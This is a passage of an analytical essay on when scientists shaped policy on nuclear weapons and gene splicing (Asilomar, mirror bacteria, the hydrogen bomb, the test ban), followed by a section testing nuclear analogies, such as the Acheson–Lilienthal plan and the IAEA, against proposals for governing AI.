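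The biologists also had few people to persuade, because in 1974 only a small number of laboratories had the necessary enzymes, vectors and skills, and most of the researchers knew one another. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford biologist who had developed one of the first useful vectors, supplied it to others on condition that they did not use it for certain dangerous experiments. This gave him a little of the control that the Acheson–Lilienthal board had hoped to get from uranium, but it could not last, because anyone who had the vector could easily make more of it in bacteria.

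Commercial pressure was still weak. The Asilomar statement noted that the technique had "as yet" no practical application, and Genentech, the first company built around it, was founded in 1976. In 1977, biologists in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a vector that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved vector, but the episode was an early sign that competition could lead scientists to break the rules. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions need to act early, because once companies dominate a field it is too late.

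### Cambridge and the case against self-regulation

On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard and MIT's gene-splicing research. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake", he said, and he wanted the public to take a major part in the decision. Biologists spoke on both sides. The city council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments and set up a review board made up mostly of residents without expertise in the field.

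According to Issues in Science and Technology, the board met in public twice a week that autumn. Scientists explained their experiments and debated safety with opponents. The board then accepted the research under stricter rules than NIH's, including a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council passed these rules in February 1977. Other university towns held similar reviews, and none simply adopted the federal guidelines.

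Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so local regulation at least did not drive the research away. The essay also credits public participation with building the trust the industry needed. That is plausible, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway.

Critics of Asilomar object most to its narrow agenda. The biologists asked only how to do the experiments safely, and avoided asking whether to do them, who would profit and what governments might do with the results. They also had an interest in the answer because they wanted to resume their work. When members of Congress proposed binding laws in 1977 and 1978, many of the same scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. Britain took a broader approach by including trade unionists and representatives of the public in the national advisory group on genetic manipulation it set up in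 1976.

Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants had three and a half days and could barely agree on safety. If they had also debated weapons and human genetics, they would probably have settled nothing, and the pause might have collapsed. Defenders also point out that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, in public, before anyone had been hurt. Some biologists, however, attacked Asilomar as too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the danger was imaginary and the rules a waste of time.

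NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onwards as evidence of safety accumulated, and nobody has traced an epidemic to gene splicing. This does not prove that the rules prevented one, since most of the experiments may have been harmless from the start. But the biologists did not know that in 1974, and the rules were easy to loosen when they learned more. Asilomar's exclusion of weapons is harder to defend. The conference could not have stopped the Soviet programme, but the exclusion left the most famous safety rules in biology dealing only with accidents.

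### Mirror bacteria and the 2025 anniversary

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

Immune systems recognise and break down invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It would have trouble digesting some foods, but could live on nutrients that have no left or right form. The authors, several of whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves, concluded that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural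 enemies. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and they asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. They did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

Two months later, about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The organisers invited ethicists, lawyers and security experts as well as biologists, and the agenda included mirror life and, this time, biological weapons. Because the subjects and participants were so varied, the organisers did not try to produce one set of rules as the 1975 meeting had, and working groups wrote separate appeals. The broader agenda answered the old complaint about a narrow one, but the lack of common rules supported the defenders' point that breadth makes agreement harder.

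Scientists continued to discuss mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025, where they disagreed mainly about which earlier steps to restrict. A ban on the finished bacterium would hinder researchers little, but some of the components, such as a mirror ribosome that would make mirror proteins, could also help drug developers. UNESCO's advisers recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. No treaty specifically forbids building them for peaceful research, so restraint still depends mostly on scientists and their funders, as it did in 1974. Berg's pause lasted seven months, but the scientists who issued the 2024 warning want theirs to hold indefinitely, even though the work is getting easier.

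## When scientists' roles succeeded and when they failed

The scores below apply to the scientists who wanted to limit or control a technology. Biological weapons and gene splicing have separate rows because they turned out differently.

| Case | Access | Adoption | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings about the bomb, 1944–45 | Partial: Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill, but Szilard's petition never reached Truman | No: Truman used the bomb without a demonstration and told Stalin almost nothing | None |
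| US Atomic Energy Act, 1945–46 | Yes: scientists testified and advised McMahon | Partial: a civilian commission, but strict secrecy | Partial: civilians ran a programme that mostly made weapons |
| International control, 1946 | Yes: Oppenheimer drafted most of the report | Partial: Baruch altered the plan and the Soviet Union refused it | None |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Yes: the commission asked for the GAC's opinion | No: Truman went ahead | None |
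| Test ban, 1958–63 | Yes: governments sent scientists to negotiate | Partial: a treaty that allowed underground tests and ignored the experts' network | Partial: much less fallout, but the arms race went on |
| Missile defence, 1967–72 | Yes: scientists advised presidents and testified to Congress | Mostly: treaty limits, after a lost Senate vote | Partial: few interceptors, but many more warheads |
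| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Yes: Meselson knew Kissinger | Yes: Nixon renounced germs and toxins | Partial: the American programme ended and the Soviet one grew |
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | Yes: biologists ran the process themselves | Yes: a pause, then NIH guidelines | Probably: no known epidemic, but the danger may have been small |

Scientists had good access in seven of the eight cases, so access can't explain why some got what they wanted and others didn't. They were better at getting their proposals adopted than at achieving the intended effects, mostly because another government could continue whatever the United States had given up.

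Scientists do not necessarily deserve the credit for a high score. The Pentagon's civilian leaders, for example, wanted to give up biological weapons anyway. The scores also depend on which scientists are assessed. Teller and Lawrence would get a yes in every column for the hydrogen bomb, although they had no official committee behind them. They were offering a weapon that the Joint Chiefs, Truman and most of the public wanted.

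### Eight possible conditions

People who write about these cases suggest various conditions for success, which here means only that officials adopted the scientists' main advice. A condition is not sufficient if scientists ever failed when it was met, and not necessary if they ever succeeded without it.

| Condition | Present, but the advice failed | Absent, but the advice succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
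| A powerful sponsor who already wants an answer | Eisenhower and a full test ban | The campaign against missile bases near cities, 1968–69 |
| A narrow question | Whether to build the hydrogen bomb | Who should run the whole US nuclear programme |
| Unity among experts | The UN's scientific committee, 1946 | Civilian control, when Oppenheimer backed the Army's bill |
| A legal seat | The GAC, 1949 | Meselson, 1969–70 |
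| Control of the draft text | The Acheson–Lilienthal report | Nixon's decision on biological weapons, which officials drafted |
| Freedom from secrecy | International control, a public debate from March 1946 | Toxins, which Meselson discussed in a private paper for Kissinger |
| A willing adversary | A full test ban, early 1960 | Nixon's renunciation, which did not depend on Soviet agreement |
| Political skill | Vannevar Bush's attempt to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | Civilian control, which newcomers to Washington campaigned for |

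None of the eight conditions is necessary or sufficient for success, but any of them could improve the odds. The best way to find out which do is to compare cases that were alike in most other respects.

### Domestic and international control in 1946

Many of the same scientists campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy at home and international control abroad, in the same months and with the same prestige. They had more say over the international plan, since Oppenheimer drafted most of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, while lawyers wrote the McMahon bill. Both proposals had sponsors in Washington. Truman signed the McMahon bill into law, but the international plan failed at the United Nations, where control of the draft and a sponsor at home were not enough.

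The Act needed approval only from Congress and the President, but the plan also needed Stalin's agreement. This supports the idea that scientists who propose a treaty need a willing adversary. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two proposals also required different sacrifices from Americans. The United States kept its bombs under the Act, which changed who was in charge of them, but would eventually have given them up under the plan.

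The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 offers a closer comparison, because the same scientists lobbied the same senators about the same bill and won on civilian control but lost on secrecy. Their access and political skill were much the same on both issues, so neither explains the difference. However, they had allies in Congress on civilian control and almost none on secrecy. Nixon's different decisions on biological and chemical weapons likewise followed what Pentagon officials already wanted.

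### The advisers of 1949 and 1958

A sympathetic president helped scientific advisers more than legal standing did. An Act of Congress guaranteed the GAC a hearing, but Truman overruled it after all eight members at its October 1949 meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The President's Science Advisory Committee had no such legal protection, but it worked for Eisenhower, who was interested in a test ban. In August 1958, he proposed treaty talks the day after the Geneva experts, two of them members of that committee, reported.

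Other circumstances favoured the advisers of 1958. Truman was responding to the first Soviet atomic bomb, while Eisenhower was responding to protests about fallout and a Soviet offer to stop testing. But Eisenhower's interest did not produce a full ban, partly because the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one. The GAC's legal status did more to protect the committee than to protect its advice.

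### The Geneva experts in 1958 and 1959

In August 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists signed a joint report on how to detect nuclear tests. Sixteen months later, under the same two chairmen, they could not agree on how strong a signal an underground explosion sends. New data and the theory of decoupling explain some of the change. But the experts' agreement also depended on what their governments wanted. In 1958 both delegations had a reason to produce an encouraging report. By 1959 a small change in seismic magnitude could mean many more demands to inspect Soviet territory, and every scientist's position matched his nationality.

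So it is misleading to treat scientists' unity as independent of the negotiation they join. The 1959 group also had a narrower agenda, dealing mainly with a few seismic readings, while the 1958 conference had covered tests in the air, under water, underground and at high altitude. A narrow agenda later helped the biologists at Asilomar to agree, but at Geneva the governments disagreed most over the narrow question.

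### Political skill and secrecy

Political skill is hard to test because people tend to attribute it to whoever won. The best comparison is between Szilard and Bush at the start of the bomb project, when both sought government money for research. In 1939 Szilard persuaded a friend of Roosevelt's to deliver Einstein's letter in person. Roosevelt set up a committee. According to Palladium, it authorised $6,000 for fission research and took months to pay it.

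In 1940 Bush wanted a new agency for weapons research that would report directly to the President. He first gathered support in the armed forces, Congress and the White House, and Roosevelt approved the plan in less than ten minutes. The next year Bush brought Roosevelt an official British report on the bomb and left with approval for a far larger fission programme. Some complained that Bush's agency was an end run around the established channels, and he later wrote that this was "exactly what it was". But he held others to official channels, disregarding an unofficial version of the British report and waiting months for the official one.

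Bush was better at Washington politics than Szilard. He also had better evidence, because the British report concluded that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, whereas in 1939 nobody knew whether one was possible. His political skill helped him less when he wanted restraint. Roosevelt and Churchill settled their postwar atomic policy without him in 1944, and in 1952 he found no support for postponing the hydrogen bomb test. Political skill seems to have helped scientists most when they offered something officials could already see a use for.

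Secrecy more clearly affected who could take part. Truman forbade officials and advisers to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public, while the physicists who fought the missile base near Chicago were able to campaign because they could work from published figures. Openness probably would not have led Truman to accept the GAC's advice, since most Americans supported his decision.

In these cases, it helped scientists most to have a powerful official, or a group of them, who already wanted something close to what they proposed. This makes it harder to give the scientists credit, because the more an official already wanted the result, the less the advice can have changed. The best evidence of real influence comes from October 1945 and the winter of 1968–69, when scientists held up plans that the government expected to carry out, and politicians with their own reasons for disliking those plans then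 acted against them. In the American system, delaying something usually takes fewer allies than creating it. The GAC could not delay the hydrogen bomb because Truman could decide the matter in private, without first needing a vote in Congress.

### Do scientists need power of their own?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied how Szilard and Bohr failed to influence nuclear policy. They concluded that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough, and that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably has to be the one making them. In Palladium, Lerangis adds that Szilard never organised his colleagues well, while Bush had a plan and people used to working in a hierarchy.

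Their view fits the wartime cases very well. It also fits the hydrogen bomb, where even three of the five atomic energy commissioners, one of them a physicist, could not stop Truman. But if a seat on the commission doesn't count as being the decision-maker, then only the President qualifies, and the theory comes close to being circular. Even Presidents are not always powerful enough. Truman could not bring about international control, however much he might have wanted it.

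The evidence for the theory also comes mainly from failures. Meselson never held a post with any power over biological weapons, but he probably affected the decision on toxins. An adviser with a few such successes would be unreliable in Burja and Lerangis's sense but still worth listening to. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* draws a different lesson from Szilard's career, that scientists are often most effective when they create institutions that influence policy indirectly. Szilard helped found several, including the Federation of Atomic Scientists and the Pugwash conferences. How much Pugwash contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is uncertain, but it was still bringing American and Soviet scientists together years after his death.

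### Political sophistication

Zaidi and Dafoe are more optimistic. They think technical experts can make policy more effective and cooperative, but that experts' influence depends on how well they understand politics. They advise experts to study the political landscape and look for allies, even if this means doing less research.

Plenty of evidence shows that officials thought the atomic scientists naive. George Kennan of the State Department met some of them in 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". The scientists were also slow to react to events. The Canadian spy case and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared, and they had no effective answer to either.

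But Zaidi and Dafoe themselves trace this slowness to the scientists' distance from Truman's inner circle. A shrewder lobbyist outside the circle would have heard the news just as late. And if the failure of international control was overdetermined, as they believe, no amount of sophistication would have prevented it. Their advice makes more sense for domestic questions. Thorfin Hogness, for example, found the right ally in Eisenhower, and their 1946 meeting led to the rewording of the amendment on military liaison.

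Officials also had ways to weaken scientists that did not depend on the scientists' naivety. In early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin, under a law against private negotiation with foreign governments. The FBI began investigating Einstein in 1950 and collected more than 1,500 pages on him. *Containing science*, a dissertation on scientists who opposed the arms race, argues that the US government went to great lengths to neutralise their case for disarmament. This explains Oppenheimer's exclusion better than any lack of skill does. It is less convincing for the years after Sputnik, when the government brought some critics of the arms race into the White House.

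### Epistemic communities

In *Introduction* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas offers a theory of when governments listen to experts. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to promote. Such a community gains influence when leaders are uncertain, often after a crisis. Its members explain the problem to leaders, which can change what those leaders think their interests are. If members then take posts in government agencies and international bodies, their ideas can last.

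Haas still thought politics mattered. He described two views of what leaders do after a shock. Students of organisations expect them to turn to whoever offers credible technical advice, while students of politics expect them to accept only advice that serves ends they already have. The first Soviet atomic test and Sputnik allow a rough comparison of the two views. After the Soviet test, Truman's government consulted its official scientists and then overruled them. After Sputnik, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House, where they could help him resist the armed services' demands for more missiles. The political view fits these cases better, because both presidents were under pressure to answer a Soviet success but only Eisenhower wanted the advice his scientists were likely to give.

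Haas also observed that when evidence is ambiguous and experts disagree, governments tend to decide on political grounds, and leaders can use the uncertainty to justify waiting. Washington seems to have done both over the test ban in 1959 and 1960. Even agreement among experts may not lead to cooperation. Haas cites international commodity agreements, where experts agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. Similarly, the members of the UN's scientific committee agreed in 1946 that control was feasible, but they gave neither government a reason to want it.

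The theory works best for missile defence, where leaders had only theories of nuclear war to guide them. Even there, the community was less united than the definition suggests. Adler (1992) found that it was several factions with enough common ground to work together against their rivals.

According to Haas, an epistemic community differs from an interest group because its members would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect. Hans Bethe partly met this standard in 1959. He accepted the theory of decoupling but kept arguing for a test ban because he did not think the Soviet Union would cheat.

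### Gilpin on divided scientists

Robert Gilpin's 1962 book on the atomic scientists starts from their disagreements. He argued that nobody can separate technical analysis from political choice in practice. In *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review of the book, Levine writes that Gilpin wanted both advisers and officials to recognise that an expert speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed citizen. Gilpin also thought advice improved when "scientists of opposed political persuasions are pitted against one another", as the Federation of American Scientists quotes him. He favoured studies in which government and outside experts worked together for several months.

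The dispute between Bethe and Teller supports Gilpin's main point. Both accepted that a country could muffle an underground test. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962), by an Air Force historian, points out that they disagreed about whether to trust the Soviet government. Bethe wrote in August 1960 that the Soviet negotiators were sincere, and about a year later the Soviet Union resumed testing. That was embarrassing for him, but it did not settle the argument, because no treaty prohibited the tests.

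Gilpin's remedy would probably have helped in 1958. If Bethe's panel had included a determined opponent of the ban, it might have thought of decoupling before the Geneva conference instead of afterwards. But better advice is not necessarily more influential, because officials who hear two scientists disagree can choose the one they like.

Reviewers disagreed about whether Gilpin followed his own rule. Kirkus Reviews praised his "scrupulous dispassion". Levine admired the book but placed Gilpin close to Teller on the test ban, and wished he had admitted it. Davidon was much harsher in *Blind to Reality*, objecting that Gilpin had treated Szilard, Pauling and the Pugwash conferences as a single school, and had reported the discouraging seismic data of 1959 without mentioning that explosions in salt later gave signals two and a half times stronger than those in rock. Gilpin had called scientists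 full partners in making nuclear policy, but Davidon replied that other people decided which scientists to hear and when. The cases mostly support Davidon. Truman's government, for example, heard the GAC in full, then stopped reappointing its leading members when it no longer wanted their advice.

### The democratic objection

Many people think scientists should not have too much influence, though this section has so far counted influence as success. In his farewell address of January 1961, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Levine argued that "political choice in a democracy is the function of elected decision-makers". He thought soldiers had long accepted this, economists were starting to, and physicists still had to learn it. Haas reports similar worries among political theorists, who fear that handing decisions to specialists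 shuts out the public and ignores whatever falls outside the specialists' field.

Some scientists did want to rule. In the 1920s Szilard imagined a society he called the Bund, which would select gifted teenagers, train them and place them in key institutions. According to Palladium, he wrote that "it was supposed to represent the state", and he still had the Bund in mind when he argued with the Army about the bomb. As late as 1962 he complained that wisdom had no chance to prevail in Washington, but by then his remedy was a lobby, an ordinary part of democratic politics.

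The usual answer to the fear of a scientific takeover is that scientists never came close to ruling. Officials wanted them "on tap, not on top", a phrase quoted in The Nuclear World, and overruled them whenever they chose. That is a good answer, but it doesn't cover self-regulation. At Asilomar, biologists proposed the rules for their own research, so the people of Cambridge had reason to demand a say.

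A different reply is that secrecy denied voters and most members of Congress the facts they needed to judge nuclear policy before 1945 and for much of the following decade. Someone with secret knowledge was going to shape that policy in any case, as General Groves did by forecasting a long American monopoly. When scientists published what they legally could, as they did about missile defence, they gave the public more control over the decision.

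The objection therefore applies most to confidential advisers and self-regulators, and least to public campaigners. Gilpin's rule that experts should say when they are speaking as citizens would help a little. But the Scientific Panel of 1945 said it had no special competence in politics, and its political advice still carried the authority of four famous physicists.

### The limits of eight cases

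Eight conditions, each present or absent, make 256 possible combinations, but there are only eight cases. No method can separate the conditions properly with so little evidence. The cases also aren't independent, because Oppenheimer appears in the first four, Bethe appears in several, and later scientists knew what had happened to earlier ones.

Nearly all the cases are American, and historians know much less about advice to the Soviet, British or French governments. Some of the conditions may be specific to the American system, in which a scientist who loses in the White House can try Congress or the newspapers, as Sakharov could not. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) finds a similar narrowness in the wider research, most of which looks at groups of scientists and at single cases.

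The cases are also famous, usually because somebody fought over them. Successful advice that officials accepted without a dispute, such as the advice against Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, rarely becomes well known, and there may be many more examples. There may also be many unrecorded failures, because an adviser guessed that a proposal was hopeless and never put it forward.

Judging influence also requires some idea of what would have happened without the advice. Haas recommends comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and identifying which outcomes its influence ruled out. Hardly anyone has done this for the nuclear cases. York's account of what might have happened if the United States had delayed its hydrogen bomb is the most careful attempt, though it relies on hindsight.

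Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a partial way round the problem. They treat the whole struggle over international control as a single observation, which one large accident could have changed, so they focus less on how it ended than on how people formed beliefs and made choices. For example, the records show fairly clearly that secrecy misled American officials about their own stockpile, regardless of what the talks could have achieved. But we can learn more from this approach about how advice reached officials than about whether better advice would have changed the outcome.

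## What nuclear institutions can and cannot teach the designers of AI institutions

People who want to govern AI are borrowing from nuclear history. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Others want a research laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 that governments should agree by 2027 on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight.

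### How to test an analogy

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May offered a method for officials who are about to act on a historical comparison. The officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. They then list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) adds that they should work out what these imply and repeat the exercise with several past cases.

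One of Neustadt and May's examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that scientists linked to the 1918 flu pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. A list of differences between 1918 and 1976 would have included the lack of any known spread beyond the base and the availability of antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 did not have to treat the pneumonia that often followed flu. The government stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the pandemic never came.

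Leaders seldom make such lists. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to study how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that they used analogies to make decisions, not only to defend them afterwards, and that past cases helped them judge what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake, what to do, how likely it was to work, whether it was right and what might go wrong. One of the main cases they used was the Korean War. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out in 1964 that South Korea had had a stable government and the backing of the United Nations, and that South Vietnam had neither. His colleagues kept the comparison anyway, so a list of differences helps only if the people in charge are willing to use it.

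Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, draws on this research to explain that people choose poor analogies because a past case looks similar on the surface or comes to mind easily. Both are true of the atomic bomb as an analogy for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, reports that a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that the US Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Historical analogies can also influence the public. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* cites a study in which they moved opinion on foreign policy by about 7 percent.

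### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English that use nuclear history or strategy to draw lessons for AI. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations. She sorted the remaining 43 by the problem they address.

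| Problem | Nuclear material studied | A lesson drawn for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early development | The years from fission to the Baruch Plan | Do not postpone safety work in the hope of keeping a lead secret |
| Security and strategy | Deterrence and arms races | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Control hardware, because software is hard to inspect |
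| Domestic safety rules | Reactor regulation and liability law | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can supply useful concepts, warnings and bold options even if the two technologies are not very alike. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power would hold back from rushing to build superintelligence because its rivals could attack the data centres involved. The philosopher Toby Ord took a warning from Soviet spying at Los Alamos. He argued that even with Los Alamos's level of security, rivals would stay close behind a leading AI project, leaving it little time to work on safety at the end. Several writers have revived a bold option, an international monopoly, because governments seriously discussed one in 1946.

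The three uses are not equally convincing. Hendrycks's concept still requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely in some respects, since deterrence fails if rivals cannot see a project or damage it. The warnings are almost too easy to produce, because no comparison can fail if a difference between two technologies counts as a lesson as much as a likeness does. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy, because someone who thinks it worthless is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it. The last use claims the least and is the easiest to accept. The Acheson–Lilienthal report shows that officials can consider giving up a great deal of sovereignty, though not that they will do so.

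### Objections to the comparison

Many critics of the nuclear analogy start from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear energy's most important geopolitical use is in weapons, whereas most uses of AI will probably be commercial. The value of AI also rises gradually with its performance, while a single crude bomb changes a country's position in the world. Private companies also lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) counts 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments.

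In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear energy, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that the best precedent depends on how AI develops. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, governments could borrow from nuclear governance. If it poses little risk, they could leave most decisions to technical communities, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is a better guide, because its governance relied on researchers' shared norms and on bodies that researchers trusted.

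The case of encryption is mainly a warning. The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption software and failed, because people could copy and publish the code. Vermeer therefore advises against any scheme that relies heavily on controlling software or a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves.

Vermeer's scenarios are useful, but the same AI capability can pass from one to another. Only a company with enormous resources can build a leading model, but Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind were free to download, and in late 2026 the best of these still trail the leaders by only months. A capability that starts out expensive and easy to monitor can therefore soon become cheap and widespread. Vermeer also classes genetic engineering as having no dual use, based on policy at the time of Asilomar, but Soviet leaders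 had already decided by then to use it for weapons.

Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the analogy helpful here because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But a bomb does its damage at once, while a model does it later, through the people who misuse it, and no nuclear power ever released its weapons for the public to use and improve. Gibbons also wants the US government to have more time to deal with the risks of advanced AI, and a crash programme like the Manhattan Project would probably give it less.

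*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, warns that comparing AI with a nuclear attack can encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison. Since both analogies are nuclear, which part of nuclear history is used can matter as much as whether it is used at all.

### Testing the 1946 plan against AI

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under one international authority. It relied on four supposed facts about nuclear energy, and not all of them proved true even for nuclear weapons.

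| What the plan relied on | Nuclear weapons since 1946 | AI chips | Trained models and software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A scarce essential material | Ore proved common, but enriched uranium and plutonium stayed scarce | Largely true for now | False: copying costs almost nothing |
| Large, visible plants | True at first, less so as enrichment plants shrank | True of the biggest data centres | False: a model fits on a disk |
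| Few capable states | True: ten have acquired nuclear weapons | Partly true, but companies own most of the chips | False once a model is public |
| Separable safe uses | Partly true: most reactor fuel is too dilute for a bomb | False: the same chips can train any model | Mostly false |

The supply of chips that train advanced models depends on very few companies. AI Frontiers describes how Nvidia dominates their design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Chips are more like enriched uranium than like ore, because sand is common but hardly anyone can turn it into an advanced chip.

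Some chips already get past controls. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and expects Chinese companies to learn to make their own. Hatz, citing a study of computing power by Girish Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Imperfect controls can still be worth having. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever had them, and one of those, South Africa, gave its weapons up.

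**Visible plants.** Suppose, for illustration, that training a leading model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips for a month or 10,000 for most of a year. With cooling, 100,000 chips might draw 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite pictures and electricity records would probably reveal a site that large.

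But suppose also that better methods cut the computing required to a third every year. After three years, 3,600 chips could train an equally capable model in a month, and they could fit in an ordinary industrial building. An inspector who looked only for sites with 100,000 chips would miss them. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, but nobody has found a comparable limit for training a model. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more sites, or accept that it could control only the newest capabilities.

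Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. This somewhat resembles 1946, when two governments could have settled most questions of nuclear control between them. But neither government owns most of the chips, so each would have to control its own companies before it could promise anything to the other.

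**Safe uses.** Peaceful and military nuclear work overlap more than Klyman and Piliero allow. They think there is a hard line between the two, because enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium have no peaceful purpose. But France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and the board of 1946 rejected relying on inspection alone because peaceful and military work had so much in common. Klyman and Piliero are right that the line is harder to draw for AI. The same model can help a chemist design a drug or a poison, and no measurement of the model separates safe uses from dangerous ones the way the percentage of uranium-235 does for reactor fuel.

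Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which resembles the board's idea of denaturing reactor fuel but is much easier to undo. Klyman and Piliero report that anyone with a model's weights can easily and cheaply remove its guardrails through some extra training.

Nuclear inspectors detect theft by comparing the material a plant holds with the amount it should hold. That method cannot detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Models are also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which would fit on a single disk and take a little over two hours to send over a fast internet connection.

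A rival may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warns that adversaries can draw on the abilities of publicly released American models this way, without breaking into any military system. Nuclear materials differ in this respect, because plutonium has to be physically produced and can't be copied by interacting with someone else's reactor.

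Designers can therefore use the 1946 approach mostly before a model exists, when a company still needs a great many chips in one place or under one owner to train it. Controls at that stage could slow the first appearance of a dangerous capability. Once someone has published the weights, an authority like the one proposed in 1946 could no longer control the model by owning it.

### How the IAEA acquired its powers

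President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He asked much less of countries than Acheson and Lilienthal had. Countries would keep their bombs, mines and plants, and contribute some fissile material to an international bank, which would supply it for peaceful uses. The Soviet government at first would not discuss the idea without a ban on using nuclear weapons. India's representative, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that inspectors would visit poor countries that asked for help while the nuclear powers went on making bombs.

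Eighty-one countries approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. The bank never became important, because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers. Safeguards, the agency's system of records and inspections, became its main contribution to security, but they started very small.

| Stage | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
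| --- | --- | --- |
| First rules, 1961 | Small reactors that a country had placed under safeguards | Almost everything else |
| Wider rules, 1965–68 | Larger reactors, then plants that process fuel | Plants that a country had not placed under safeguards |
| Agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the early 1970s | All nuclear material that a country declared | Secret material and plants |
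| Additional Protocol, 1997 | More records and places, at short notice, with samples from the environment | Countries that do not accept it |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Under the safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the diversion of enough material for a bomb early enough for other countries to respond. It sets that amount at eight kilograms for plutonium.

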